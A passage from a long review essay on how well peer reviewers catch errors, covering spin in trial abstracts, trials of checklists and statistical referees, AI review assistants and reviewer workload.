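which gives 9.5 in the example and still works when there is no overlap. Using it led to better decisions than the common practice of never inspecting anything twice.

The simple formula assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, so its estimate is too low when some are harder for everyone. Suppose a program has 100 faults, half as easy to find as the SQL injection in the 2021 experiment (65%) and half as hard as the unchecked number (21%). Two reviewers would each find about 43, with about 23 in common, so they would find 63 between them. The formula would give an estimate of about 80 faults in all, so the reviewers would expect 17 more when 37 remained.

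Tests on real inspections found the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attributed the low estimates to assumptions that software doesn't fully meet, and proposed a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concluded that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial. That is discouraging for journals, which often rely on two or three referees.

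The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer looks only for security problems and another only for arithmetic mistakes, they will find few of the same faults however thorough they are, and the formula gives a higher estimate of the remaining faults when the overlap is small. Following the advice to choose checkers for their differences therefore helps them find more errors but makes it harder to estimate how many they have missed.

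### Applying the results to research papers

Reviewers find far more faults when they look for a particular kind, which is the most useful result for people who check research. For example, an editor could ask one referee to check whether any of a model's test data was also used to train it, instead of asking for general comments. But the request has to bring a recognisable fault to mind. Cole's readers, who were told to look for discrepancies of any kind in a trial report, found fewer than 5% of them. In the 2021 experiment, the warning helped nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection but only 13% of those who had missed the unchecked number. AI safety is a young field with few textbook examples of error, so prompts may help less there until people have catalogued its common mistakes.

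The experiments are a poorer guide to errors that no test can reveal. A reviewer who suspects a fault in the vacation program can enter a negative number and check the result, but most papers contain nothing that can be run this way. A false conclusion about how a drug works, or why a model behaved as it did, doesn't cause a crash. When the code behind a paper is available, someone can run it, but referees seldom do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) quotes a scientist who said that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code in which an AI reviewer had found a serious problem.

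Running the code also isn't enough if the checker doesn't know what the code is supposed to compute. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) includes a function that estimated interest rates between known points along a straight line, although the convention in that field was to use a logarithmic method. An AI reviewer judged the function correct in all five attempts, because nothing in the code itself was wrong. A program that scores a model's honesty could likewise run without errors while measuring something else. A reviewer would need to understand the research question as well as the code to notice the fault.

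These experiments also measured people who had sat down to read about 150 lines of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, human reviewers in open-source AI research projects were commenting on code at less than half their early-2024 rate, and that AI agents now write many of the comments instead.

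## Overstated conclusions and whether readers and referees discount them

A paper can have working code, sound methods and correct numbers and still mislead readers in its conclusion. Most research on this problem, known as spin, concerns clinical trials, because investigators normally name one measure in advance, the primary outcome, as the main test of a treatment. If the treatment makes no statistically significant difference to that outcome, meaning that any difference is small enough to put down to chance, readers can check whether the authors admit it.

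### Techniques of spin

Authors often play down a failed primary outcome by stressing something else, such as a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients. The more comparisons they make, the more likely it is that one will look good by luck. If a treatment does nothing but each comparison has a 5% chance of favouring it, ten independent comparisons have a 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% chance of producing at least one favourable result. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) describes 43 reports of wound-care trials with no clear primary outcome. Of these reports, 74% included a non-significant result in the main text, but only 28% included one in the abstract.

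Another form of spin is to treat a null result as proof that two treatments work equally well, when the trial may simply have had too few patients to detect a difference. According to Chiu and colleagues, several audits found this to be the most common form in trials designed to show that one treatment was better.

In studies without random assignment, authors often describe a correlation in causal language. For example, a paper might say "the drug speeds recovery" because patients who chose the drug recovered sooner, even though healthier patients may have been more likely to choose it. One audit that Chiu and colleagues cite found causal language in 53% of 128 abstracts of such studies.

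Spin can be unintentional, but sometimes it is clearly deliberate. Chiu and colleagues quote a drug-company email in which the writer asked how to make an analysis sound better than it looked on the graphs. Its subject line was "spinning Serpell", after the study's lead investigator.

In *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*, Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) wrote up one invented trial with and without spin. In the trial, 120 patients with low back pain took one of two made-up drugs, Naranex or Bulofil. The primary outcome was a disability score from 0 to 24, which fell by 1.31 points more with Naranex. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, ran from −0.08 to 2.70, so it narrowly included zero.

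| | Without spin | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Naranex vs Bulofil" | "Naranex improved patient's condition compared with Bulofil" |
| Disability, all patients | A difference of 1.31 points, described as not significant | The same difference, described as an improvement |
| Pain, all patients | No significant difference | Left out |
| Subgroups | None | Benefits for women and for patients who took their medication |
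| Conclusion | No significant difference in disability, pain or safety | The results "support the effectiveness and the safety of Naranex" |

Both versions give the same correct figures for the primary outcome. The spun version misleads through its wording and its choice of other results. Calling the drugs equally good would also have been spin, because Naranex's true advantage could have been as large as 2.70 points.

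### How common spin is, and why it is hard to score

Boutron and colleagues published the best-known count of spin in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010). Among 616 trial reports published in December 2006, they found 72 with a clear primary outcome that was not statistically significant. Of these, 58% had spin in the conclusion of the abstract, 50% in the conclusion of the main text and 18% in the title. Any checks the journals made before publication had not removed this spin.

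Later audits of similar trials found about as much spin. Chiu and colleagues reviewed 35 studies and found that, among trials with non-significant primary outcomes, a median of about 60% had spin in the abstract, and about the same share had it in the main text. In 30% of the abstracts the spin was severe, which could mean that the conclusion expressed no uncertainty, ignored the failed outcome or recommended the treatment. Industry-funded trials were no more likely than others to contain spin, so readers cannot use the funding source as a warning sign.

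The individual audits report very different rates of spin. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found it in 78% of 51 abstracts. In cardiology, *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found it in 57% of 93 abstracts, while *Evaluation of “Spin” in the Abstracts of Randomized Controlled Trial Reports* found it in 27% of 66. Differences in the samples may explain part of the gap, but identifying spin also takes judgement. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026) notes that it can be hard to tell a balanced and comprehensive account from an attempt to mislead.

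A paper can contain spin even if every sentence in it is true. Reporting secondary outcomes is legitimate, and good papers usually do it. It becomes spin only when authors give those outcomes too much weight compared with the primary outcome. A checker has to compare the conclusion with the rest of the paper to judge the weighting, so someone who verifies one sentence at a time could miss the spin.

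One abstract used in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* (Shinohara et al., 2017) is a borderline case of overstatement. It described a trial of exercise as a treatment for hot flushes, and its conclusion was that there was strong evidence that exercise did not relieve them, but that it might slightly improve sleep and depression. Those secondary benefits were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Shinohara and colleagues counted the conclusion as an overstatement, but another reader might see it as a frank admission that the treatment had failed, followed by some hope about its other benefits.

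Most auditors deal with this by having two or more people score each paper and discuss their disagreements. That makes the scores more consistent, but the auditors still have no answer key to check them against, like the one an experimenter has after deliberately swapping two digits in a table.

### Whether readers discount spin

Experimenters can avoid the scoring problem by giving people different versions of the same abstract and comparing their opinions of the treatment. Boutron and colleagues did this in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They took published abstracts with spin in the conclusion, all from cancer trials with a non-significant primary outcome, and wrote a second version of each without the spin. Each of 300 clinicians, all with experience of running trials or reviewing grants, read one version and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment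 was to benefit patients.

The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports that the clinicians' average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without it, so even with spin they were not enthusiastic. Those who read the spun abstracts also rated the trials 0.59 points less rigorous. They seem to have noticed something was wrong but not fully allowed for it.

Shinohara and colleagues found no such effect among 567 Japanese primary care doctors who read abstracts of psychiatric trials. The average rating was 4.10 with an overstated conclusion and 4.18 without one, and an increase of more than about 0.3 points was unlikely given the confidence interval. The doctors also rated the validity of the overstated conclusions about one point lower. We would expect both results if the doctors discounted spin.

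But Shinohara and colleagues had made the spin easier to discount. They changed only the conclusion, and if the original abstract lacked the result for the primary outcome, they added it to both versions. More than 60% of the doctors said they had relied mainly on the results section. Two of the five overstated conclusions, including the one about exercise, stated that the treatment had failed on its primary outcome. Only 11% of the invited doctors had visited the study's website, and they were probably keener readers of research than the rest. The experiment is good evidence that informed readers can discount an overstated conclusion if the abstract includes the main result. In the 2014 experiment, the spin could also include leaving that result out.

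A newer replication, *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* (2026), used ten abstracts of trials of behavioural treatments for depression. The 190 clinicians and researchers rated the treatments 0.53 points higher when the abstracts contained spin, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.07. The paper reports no convincing support for either an effect or its absence. The best estimate is still that spin raised the ratings, so this should not be counted as a failed replication.

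The invented back-pain trial produced the largest difference. Jankowski and colleagues asked 297 people, four fifths of them students, how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that Naranex was better than Bulofil. The median answer was 1 among those who read the plain abstract and 6 among those who read the spun one. Both abstracts gave the main result and its confidence interval, so including these numbers was not enough to protect these readers from the spin.

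The readers of the plain abstract were probably wrong too. The data somewhat favoured Naranex, so a sensible answer would have been near the middle of the scale. They apparently took "no statistically significant difference" to mean that the drug was no better, which is the mistake behind false claims of equivalence. When the researchers changed the interval so that the same 1.31-point difference became just significant, the median rose to 7, with or without spin. In both cases, readers relied on what the abstract said about significance.

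People without medical training may be easier to sway. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin"*, Boutron and colleagues gave 900 patients and caregivers news stories about drug studies. Readers rated the treatments 1.7 to 2.3 points higher on a 10-point scale when the story contained spin. This comparison is rough because the news stories differed from the abstracts in more than their audience.

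Promotional language alone may have little effect on how readers rate research. In *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, Millar and Budgell added phrases such as "convincing evidence" to abstracts without changing the results, and found no measurable effect on ratings. They had tested only 36 students by January 2025, too few to rule out a small effect.

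### What referees do about spin

Some journals publish every version of a manuscript along with the referees' reports, so we can see what the referees changed. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) compared the first and last versions of 93 trial reports from such journals. Referees commented on the conclusions of 30 reports. The authors toned down 27 of those conclusions to fit the results and inflated the other 3. Nobody counted how many of the 93 first versions overstated their conclusions, so we can't calculate what share of overstatements the referees caught.

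After review, 55% of the reports still did not give adequate results for the main outcomes, and 50% did not make clear whether the people involved knew who was getting which treatment. Referees also prompted the addition of unplanned analyses to 15 reports, which did not label them as unplanned.

Lazarus and colleagues (2016) looked specifically for spin in 128 reports of treatment studies without random assignment. Referees identified at least one example in 55% of the manuscripts, and authors completely deleted 67% of the examples identified. But referees missed spin in the conclusions of 97 abstracts. They therefore caught at most 24% of cases there, even assuming that the other 31 abstracts all had spin in their conclusions and that referees caught it every time. That upper limit is slightly below the detection rates for planted errors in the *BMJ* experiments, and an abstract's conclusions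 are the part of a paper that people are most likely to read.

Referees sometimes ask authors to add spin. They did so in 15% of the manuscripts that Lazarus and colleagues studied, and in 9% the authors added it. Some referees may prefer a stronger story, which would fit the experiment by Emerson and colleagues, where referees were more lenient towards positive results.

Review seems better at adding caveats than at weakening claims. Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019), in *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, used software to compare trial reports before and after review. Across 446 reports, authors added an average of 1.39 sentences about limitations, a 56% increase, but did not hedge their claims more, as Chemistry World reported. The software counted cautious words but could not identify which claims needed them.

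Referees may catch more spin if they are asked to look for it. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American research funder, asks its referees and editors to make sure that results are free of spin. *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* found that they identified spin in 55 of 64 reports, and that authors addressed the comments on 47 of those. Asking code reviewers to look for security flaws has a similar effect, but the evidence on spin is weaker because the study had no comparison group and no independent count of the spin that referees and editors missed.

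### Machine-learning papers and AI-written abstracts

Spin is harder to define in machine learning, where authors rarely commit to a primary outcome in advance. They typically claim that their method is "state-of-the-art", meaning that it beats all earlier ones. A 2026 analysis in *Position* found that most comparisons between top models lacked the statistical support that this phrase implies. Many models with the best average score did not win consistently, won by a trivial margin, or lost first place after minor changes to the comparison. The suggested remedy is to write "ranks first on this benchmark" and report how often and by how much the method wins.

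Even when a paper has no primary outcome, a checker can compare its claims with its evidence. *RIGOURATE* (2026) uses AI models to do this for papers from two large machine-learning conferences. The models extract claims from the abstract and introduction, look for supporting passages, figures and tables in the rest of the paper, and estimate whether the evidence is strong enough. Such a system could catch a conclusion that goes beyond the reported experiments, but it could not detect that failed experiments had been left out. One prompt in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) gives a model even less evidence, asking it to rate overclaiming from 1 to 10 after reading only the abstract.

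Spin can also influence AI models. Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 language models the cancer abstracts from the 2014 experiment, and spin swayed all of them more than it had the human experts. The models also carried spin over into plain-language summaries. They could generally identify it when asked, and suitable prompts reduced its effect, so anyone who uses a model to summarise research should ask about spin explicitly.

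AI can also write persuasive abstracts for false claims. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 20 German emergency doctors and trauma surgeons each read four abstracts written by GPT-5. Half the abstracts contained deliberately false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts they rated and on 23 of the 40 false ones. They gave both kinds similar marks for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar.

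Yesil writes that doctors accepted the false abstracts almost as often as the true ones. This is a little overstated, since the rates were 58% and 78%, though with so few ratings the difference could be due to chance. The doctors read only the abstracts, so they had to judge the claims largely from what they already knew. The experiment included no abstracts written by people, so we can't tell whether the AI's polished writing made the false claims more convincing than a human author would have.

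## Trials of checklists, statistical referees and structured review

Medical journals have long tried to direct referees' attention with checklists, extra referees and fixed procedures, and researchers have tested several of these aids in randomised trials. Most of the trials measured the quality of the revised or published papers, not how many errors the referees found. To succeed on that measure, an aid had to make someone notice and report a problem, which the authors then had to fix.

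Most of the checklists come from reporting guidelines, which list the information a paper should contain. CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials, includes how the researchers generated the random sequence and how many patients dropped out. STROBE covers observational studies and ARRIVE covers animal experiments. Journals don't always mention these guidelines to referees. *Are Peer Reviewers Encouraged to Use Reporting Guidelines?*, a survey of health journals from about 2012, found mentions of them in 46% of 41 sets of instructions to referees.

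### Adding a statistician

Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested a statistical referee and a checklist in one trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical weekly. Every paper went to two clinical referees, as usual. The team randomly chose about half of the papers to go to a third referee, from a pool of 39 statisticians and other experts in methods. The clinical referees received a reporting checklist for about half of the papers, also chosen at random. Two evaluators, who did not know which papers had received which aid, scored 115 papers before and after review on 36 items worth 1 to 5 points each. The average paper scored 84.5 out of 180 before review.

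Papers with a statistical referee improved by 5.5 points more than papers without one. That is equivalent to raising five or six of the 36 items by one point, so most of the weaknesses remained. But papers without a statistical referee gained fewer than 5 points from review, so adding the referee roughly doubled the improvement. The checklist added only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

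The published 95% confidence interval for the statistician's effect, 4.3 to 6.7, seems too narrow. The improvements had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and there were 55 papers with a statistician and 60 without, which gives an interval of

5.5 ± 1.96 × 6.4 × √(1/55 + 1/60)

or about 3.2 to 7.8. The benefit is still clear. The same calculation for the checklist gives about −1.4 to 3.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit from it.

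The trial had no group with a third clinical referee, so it can't show whether the statistician helped by bringing knowledge that clinical referees often lack or whether any third reader would have helped. The largest gain was in the items on quantitative methods, which suggests that statistical knowledge mattered, but the papers' organisation and style also improved, which doesn't take statistical training. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined part of this trial with an earlier one by the same team at the same journal. Across 105 papers, adding a statistician raised quality by 0.58 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.98.

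### Checklists that nobody enforces

The referees in the 2007 trial didn't have to return the checklist, and nobody knows how many used it. Later trials with more papers and more specific requests had similarly disappointing results.

Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, ran two trials in which journals emailed referees a list of ten important items that authors often report badly. The email briefly explained each item and asked referees to request anything missing. Among 243 published reports of randomised trials, papers adequately reported an average of 69.3% of the items when referees had received the email and 66.6% when they had not, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (interval −2.6 to 8.0). Among 178 published trial protocols (detailed plans for a trial), the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Even at the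 top of the interval for the trial reports, the email would have fixed only about a quarter of the inadequately reported items.

The code experiments, where a simple prompt raised detection from 12% to 54%, may have had a different result because they counted what reviewers noticed, while Speich and colleagues counted what appeared in print. Referees may have asked for missing information that authors then did not supply. They may also have overlooked the email, which arrived separately from the journal's normal instructions, or been too busy to act on it. Speich and colleagues also describe a trial in which Jones and colleagues gave referees the primary outcome each study had registered in advance. This did not make published outcomes match the registered ones more often.

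Asking authors to complete a checklist has not worked much better. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. For half of them, chosen at random, the journal asked the authors to fill in an ARRIVE checklist and give the page where they had reported each item. None of the 672 manuscripts the journal eventually accepted, in either group, met all of the ARRIVE guideline's requirements.

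Full compliance was very demanding because it meant satisfying 38 items, but compliance with individual items hardly improved either. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant items in the checklist group and 36.8% in the control group. Only one item, on the conditions in which the animals were kept, improved significantly, from 52.1% of papers to 74.1%. In both groups, about 19% of papers said whether the people assessing the results knew which treatment each animal had received. Keeping assessors unaware of this is a basic protection against bias.

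Authors returned a completed checklist for 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, but nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts. A completed checklist therefore shows only that the author was willing to fill it in. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found that the checklists published with three papers did not match what the papers reported. For example, authors had marked the animals' state of health as "not relevant".

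Authors might make better use of a guideline while they are still writing. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) tested article templates with the guideline's items built in and found no reliable evidence that papers became more complete (*There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*).

### Making someone responsible for each item

Checklists have worked better when one person had to go through the paper item by item. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011) returned to *Medicina Clínica* and combined statistical review with a checklist. A senior statistician compared each manuscript with the relevant guideline and wrote to the authors about everything missing. He spent about 70 minutes on each paper and made about 13 suggestions.

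The trial included 92 papers that had already passed normal review. For 51 of them, the journal also sent the authors a statistician's comments. Overall quality improved in 43% of these papers, compared with 20% of the others. On a scale from 1 to 5, the additional gain was 0.25 points (interval −0.05 to 0.54), less than the 0.40 the team had hoped for. Four papers in the control group received the comments by mistake, and counting them with the papers meant to receive them raises the estimate to 0.33 (interval 0.03 to 0.63). That comparison no longer follows the original random assignment, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

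A checklist makes omissions easier to notice because the checker has to find a passage that answers each question, whereas a referee who reads from beginning to end mostly reacts to what is there. In 92% of the papers, the statistician asked for information about the sample size, such as why the researchers had chosen it. But some omissions can't be repaired. If the researchers never calculated how many patients they needed, they can't honestly supply the calculation after the study. This may be one reason the researchers followed the statistician's suggestions less closely than the ordinary referees' suggestions.

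Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, ran a smaller trial with 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*. All the manuscripts had been submitted with a completed CONSORT checklist, but on average they adequately reported only between four and five of eight core items. For half of them, a doctoral student who knew the guideline well checked the eight items and sent the authors precise requests. The check took 87 minutes per paper. After revision, those papers adequately reported an average of 7.01 items, and the others 5.68. The gain was 1.43 items after adjusting for differences in the original manuscripts, with an interval from 0.31 to 2.58. Its exact size is uncertain because the researchers had to assume final scores for six papers that the journal rejected.

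Checkers may not need to be experts if the questions are narrow enough. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019), 119 researchers who had never refereed a randomised trial used an online tool called COBPeer. After a short training course, each checked one manuscript for eight kinds of missing information. The tool split each kind into specific yes-or-no questions. They also compared the manuscript's primary outcome with the one in the trial's public registration, to see whether the authors had switched it. Switching lets authors present whichever outcome gave the best result as if they had planned it.

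Chauvin and colleagues compared these checks with the original referees' reports on the same manuscripts, using the judgement of two experienced reviewers as the correct answer:

| | Problems present | Found with COBPeer | Found in normal review | False alarms with COBPeer | False alarms in normal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting | 385 | 330 (86%) | 76 (20%) | 222 | 129 |
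| Switched primary outcome | 36 | 22 (61%) | 4 (11%) | 19 | 2 |

The tool also produced more false alarms. Specificity is the share of sound items that a checker does not flag. For incomplete reporting, it was 61% with COBPeer and 77% in normal review. For switched outcomes, it was 77% with COBPeer and 98% in normal review. Across all checks, the average paper received about two false alarms with the tool and one without it.

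For incomplete reporting, 60% of the objections made by beginners using COBPeer were correct, compared with 37% of those from normal review. The beginners still raised more false alarms, because they raised many more objections. The ordinary referees objected to about 20% of the incomplete items and 23% of the complete ones, so an editor could learn almost nothing from their objections about whether information was missing. For switched outcomes, 54% of objections were correct with the tool and 67% in normal review, although the second figure is based on only six objections.

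The tool worked better for some questions than others. The beginners noticed 16 of the 18 papers with inadequate details of the trial's registration and raised only 5 false alarms among the other 101. But they marked the reporting of harmful side effects as incomplete in 113 of the 119 papers, when it was incomplete in only 71. Deciding whether a paper has described side effects fully enough takes more judgement than checking for a registration number. The experienced reviewers counted an omission only if it would obstruct a later review of the evidence, so some of the false alarms may have been real but minor omissions.

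Chauvin and colleagues did not randomly assign papers to the two kinds of review, and the conditions favoured COBPeer. Its users had training, a single task and the knowledge that they were in a study. The ordinary referees had to assess the whole paper, and nobody had specifically asked them to check these items. The results show that journals can't count on ordinary referees to check such items unprompted, and that people with little experience can do much of this work, but they don't show that beginners are better referees. The study also measured only detection, so we don't know whether the beginners' reports would have led authors to improve their papers.

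### Flaws that are not on the list

All of these guidelines mainly cover whether authors have described what they did, and a paper can fully describe a bad method. For example, researchers might report that they gave the new drug to every second patient. That describes how they assigned treatments, but the method is not random, and a doctor could predict which treatment the next patient would get. A checker who understands why randomisation matters would object, but one who only looks for a description would accept the paper.

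The outcome measures have the same limitation. The quality scale used at *Medicina Clínica* was designed to assess the research report, not the research, so higher scores don't show that the conclusions became more reliable. We can't tell from these trials how many invalid studies the aids would have stopped.

A checklist also covers only the problems its authors thought of, which limits it more in young fields that have yet to catalogue their common mistakes. Making the list longer is not an easy solution. Hair and colleagues had to turn the ARRIVE guideline into more than 100 questions to score papers against it, and on one of those questions their trained assessors agreed no more often than by chance. A journal that uses a checklist therefore still needs someone to read the paper without one.

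### AI assistants for authors and referees

Language models could greatly reduce the effort of checking papers item by item. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested an assistant based on GPT-4 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The conference requires authors to answer 15 questions, such as whether the abstract accurately reflects the paper's contributions, and to justify each answer. The assistant compared the answers with the paper and suggested improvements. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and only they saw the results.

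More than 70% of the authors who answered a survey afterwards found the assistant useful, and a similar share said they would revise their paper or their answers. But there were only 78 responses and no control group, so the test can't show that the papers improved. Of 52 authors who described problems, 20 said the assistant was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. It generally made four to six points on each question, or 60 to 90 per paper, so authors would have a lot to sort through even if most of the points were valid.

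Goldberg and colleagues also tried to fool the assistant, and found that authors could get better scores by having an AI rewrite their justifications, including with invented claims. Unverified checklists have the same problem, but this assistant had the paper to compare with the answers. This would be a serious weakness in a system for checking AI-produced research, because the AI that did the research could also write the justifications.

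Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, at ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference. They randomly selected about half of the 44,831 submitted reviews for AI feedback. The system flagged comments that were vague or unprofessional and questions that the paper might already answer. Of the referees who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative.

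The system could have prevented some false alarms by pointing referees to passages they had overlooked. But Thakkar and colleagues designed it not to suggest new criticisms, so it wouldn't alert a referee who had missed a fatal error. The trial is good evidence that referees will act on AI feedback, but it doesn't show whether such feedback can raise the detection rate.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that another AI conference, AAAI, went further in 2026 and gave every paper submitted to its main track a clearly labelled AI-written review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a cost of less than $1 per paper. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors, referees and conference organisers preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Such opinions are a weak guide to how well reviews detect errors,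 as were the *BMJ* referees' high hopes for their training.

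## Reviewers' time, expertise and workload

An editor could choose better referees, or give referees fewer papers and more time for each, instead of giving them a checklist. Few experiments have tested this. Most studies are observational, so it is often unclear whether a referee's age or hours made a review better or were only correlated with something else that did.

Most of these studies also measure quality by editors' ratings, not by errors found. In 1998 Callaham and colleagues found that reviewers whom editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* rated more highly tended to report more of the flaws in a test manuscript, though the correlation was only moderate. But in a randomised trial described in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, people gave higher scores to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information than to the originals.

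### Who writes good reviews

Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, asked 306 of the same journal's reviewers about their training and careers, then compared the answers with the scores 32 editors had given to 2,856 of these people's reviews. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and experience of leading a funded project did not predict better reviews. The odds of writing an acceptable review were 1.85 times as high for reviewers at university-run hospitals, and 1.89 times as high for those who had assessed grant applications. Even so, all the characteristics together barely predicted review quality. Given one acceptable review and one unacceptable one, the statistical model would have identified the acceptable one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

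One reason may be that the journal had already stopped using people who regularly wrote poor reviews. Editors rated only 189 of the 2,856 reviews unsatisfactory, which left little variation to explain. A CV is evidently a poor guide to which established reviewers will do best, but someone with no background in the field might still do much worse than any of them.

Youth is the most consistent predictor of review quality across studies. Callaham and Tercier found that reviewers within ten years of finishing their training had 1.66 times the odds of writing an acceptable review, before adjustment for other differences. Black and colleagues (1998) found that *BMJ* referees did better if they were under 40 or had trained in epidemiology or statistics. However, according to Callaham and Tercier, these characteristics explained only 2% of the variation in quality.

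Callaham and Tercier also summarise a study by Evans, in which a reviewer who was under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor personally and did not know who had written the paper had an 87% chance of producing a good review. A reviewer with none of these characteristics had a 7% chance. However, only 4% of the reviewers had all four, and an editor may know people because they have reviewed well before.

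Younger referees may do better because they have more time or because their training is more recent. Editors may also invite only the most promising young researchers. Following the same reviewers for years avoids this selection problem, and Callaham and McCulloch (2011) did this with about 1,500 reviewers and almost 15,000 reviews at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Over 14 years, 92% of the reviewers got worse, according to Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010). The decline was slow, averaging 0.04 points a year on a five-point scale. At that rate, a reviewer would take 12.5 years to lose half a point, a change that earlier work had found large enough to matter to an editor.

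Callaham and McCulloch suggested several causes, including outdated knowledge, competing duties and loss of interest. In a comment on the article, Callaham added that he was no longer willing to explain all his concerns in as much detail as he used to. A veteran who writes a shorter review may get a lower score but still identify the fatal flaw. The editors may also have become harder to please, which would have lowered nearly everyone's scores. Paul and colleagues found that Chromium OS reviewers with more past reviews missed more security defects, and the reason is similarly unclear.

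A reviewer's past reviews seem a better guide to the quality of their future reviews than their CV. Callaham (2007), in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, wrote that good reviewers on average stay good for many years, although a modest proportion deteriorate. He recommended that nearly all journals routinely rate their reviewers and check the ratings about once a year.

### Hours per review

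Kulstad (2007), in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, pointed out that Callaham and Tercier had not asked reviewers how long they spent on a paper. Black and colleagues did ask, and reported that review quality rose with time up to about three hours but not beyond. Callaham and Tercier, however, describe Black and colleagues' study as finding that time did not predict quality in a regression. Both can be true if the reviewers who spent longer also differed in age or training and the regression adjusted for those differences.

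Neither version shows what would happen if an editor persuaded a referee to spend five hours on a paper instead of two. A referee may need a whole day because the paper is difficult or they don't know the field well. If these referees write average reviews, extra hours will look useless even if each one improved the review. The three-hour figure is therefore a poor basis for deciding how long to spend reviewing AI safety research.

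The *BMJ* referees who found about 30% of the planted errors spent less than two hours per review on average. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* gives averages of 117 minutes for those with training and 109 for those without. More time might have raised their detection rate, but the trial didn't vary reviewing time.

Referees in general report spending longer. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, cite surveys with averages of 8.5 hours in 2008 and 6 hours in 2009, and a median of 5 hours in 2016. *The political economy of academic publishing* reports that Austrian social scientists estimated 7.35 hours per review and wrote about 7.55 reviews each in 2019, or about 55 hours of reviewing that year. The time varies a lot between referees. In SciPinion's *Scipoll insights the current state of scientific peer review activity*, 41% of respondents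 said they typically spend two to four hours, and 7% said they spend more than 16 on certain reviews. All these figures are the referees' own estimates, and people tend to overestimate how long they work.

Aczel and colleagues also estimated the total for the world's journals. They began with the 4.70 million articles published in 2020 and assumed that these were 55% of the papers sent to referees, so journals had rejected another 3.85 million after review. Allowing three reviews for each accepted paper and two for each rejected one gives

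4.70 million × 3 + 3.85 million × 2 ≈ 21.8 million reviews

At six hours each, that is about 131 million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 74,000 people at the 1,767 hours a year that Aczel and colleagues use for the United States. The estimate is rough because the number of reviews per paper comes from a company's general knowledge of the industry, not from a count. It also leaves out conference papers, which are a large part of the AI literature.

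### Rare errors and long sessions

Every manuscript in the planted-error experiments contained many errors. In ordinary peer review, a referee may read many papers before seeing one with, say, fabricated data. Psychologists have found that people searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

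Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that some of those misses happened because people got used to answering "no" when targets were rare and pressed the key too quickly. In their experiment, letting people correct their last answer removed much of the problem. But Wolfe and colleagues found in further experiments that the effect was robust, and that people mainly became less willing to report a target rather than less able to see one.

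That reluctance can be reasonable. Suppose that a share p of images contain a target, and that an observer sees a shape that is k times as likely to appear when there is a target as when there isn't. A target is more likely than not only if

k > (1 − p) / p

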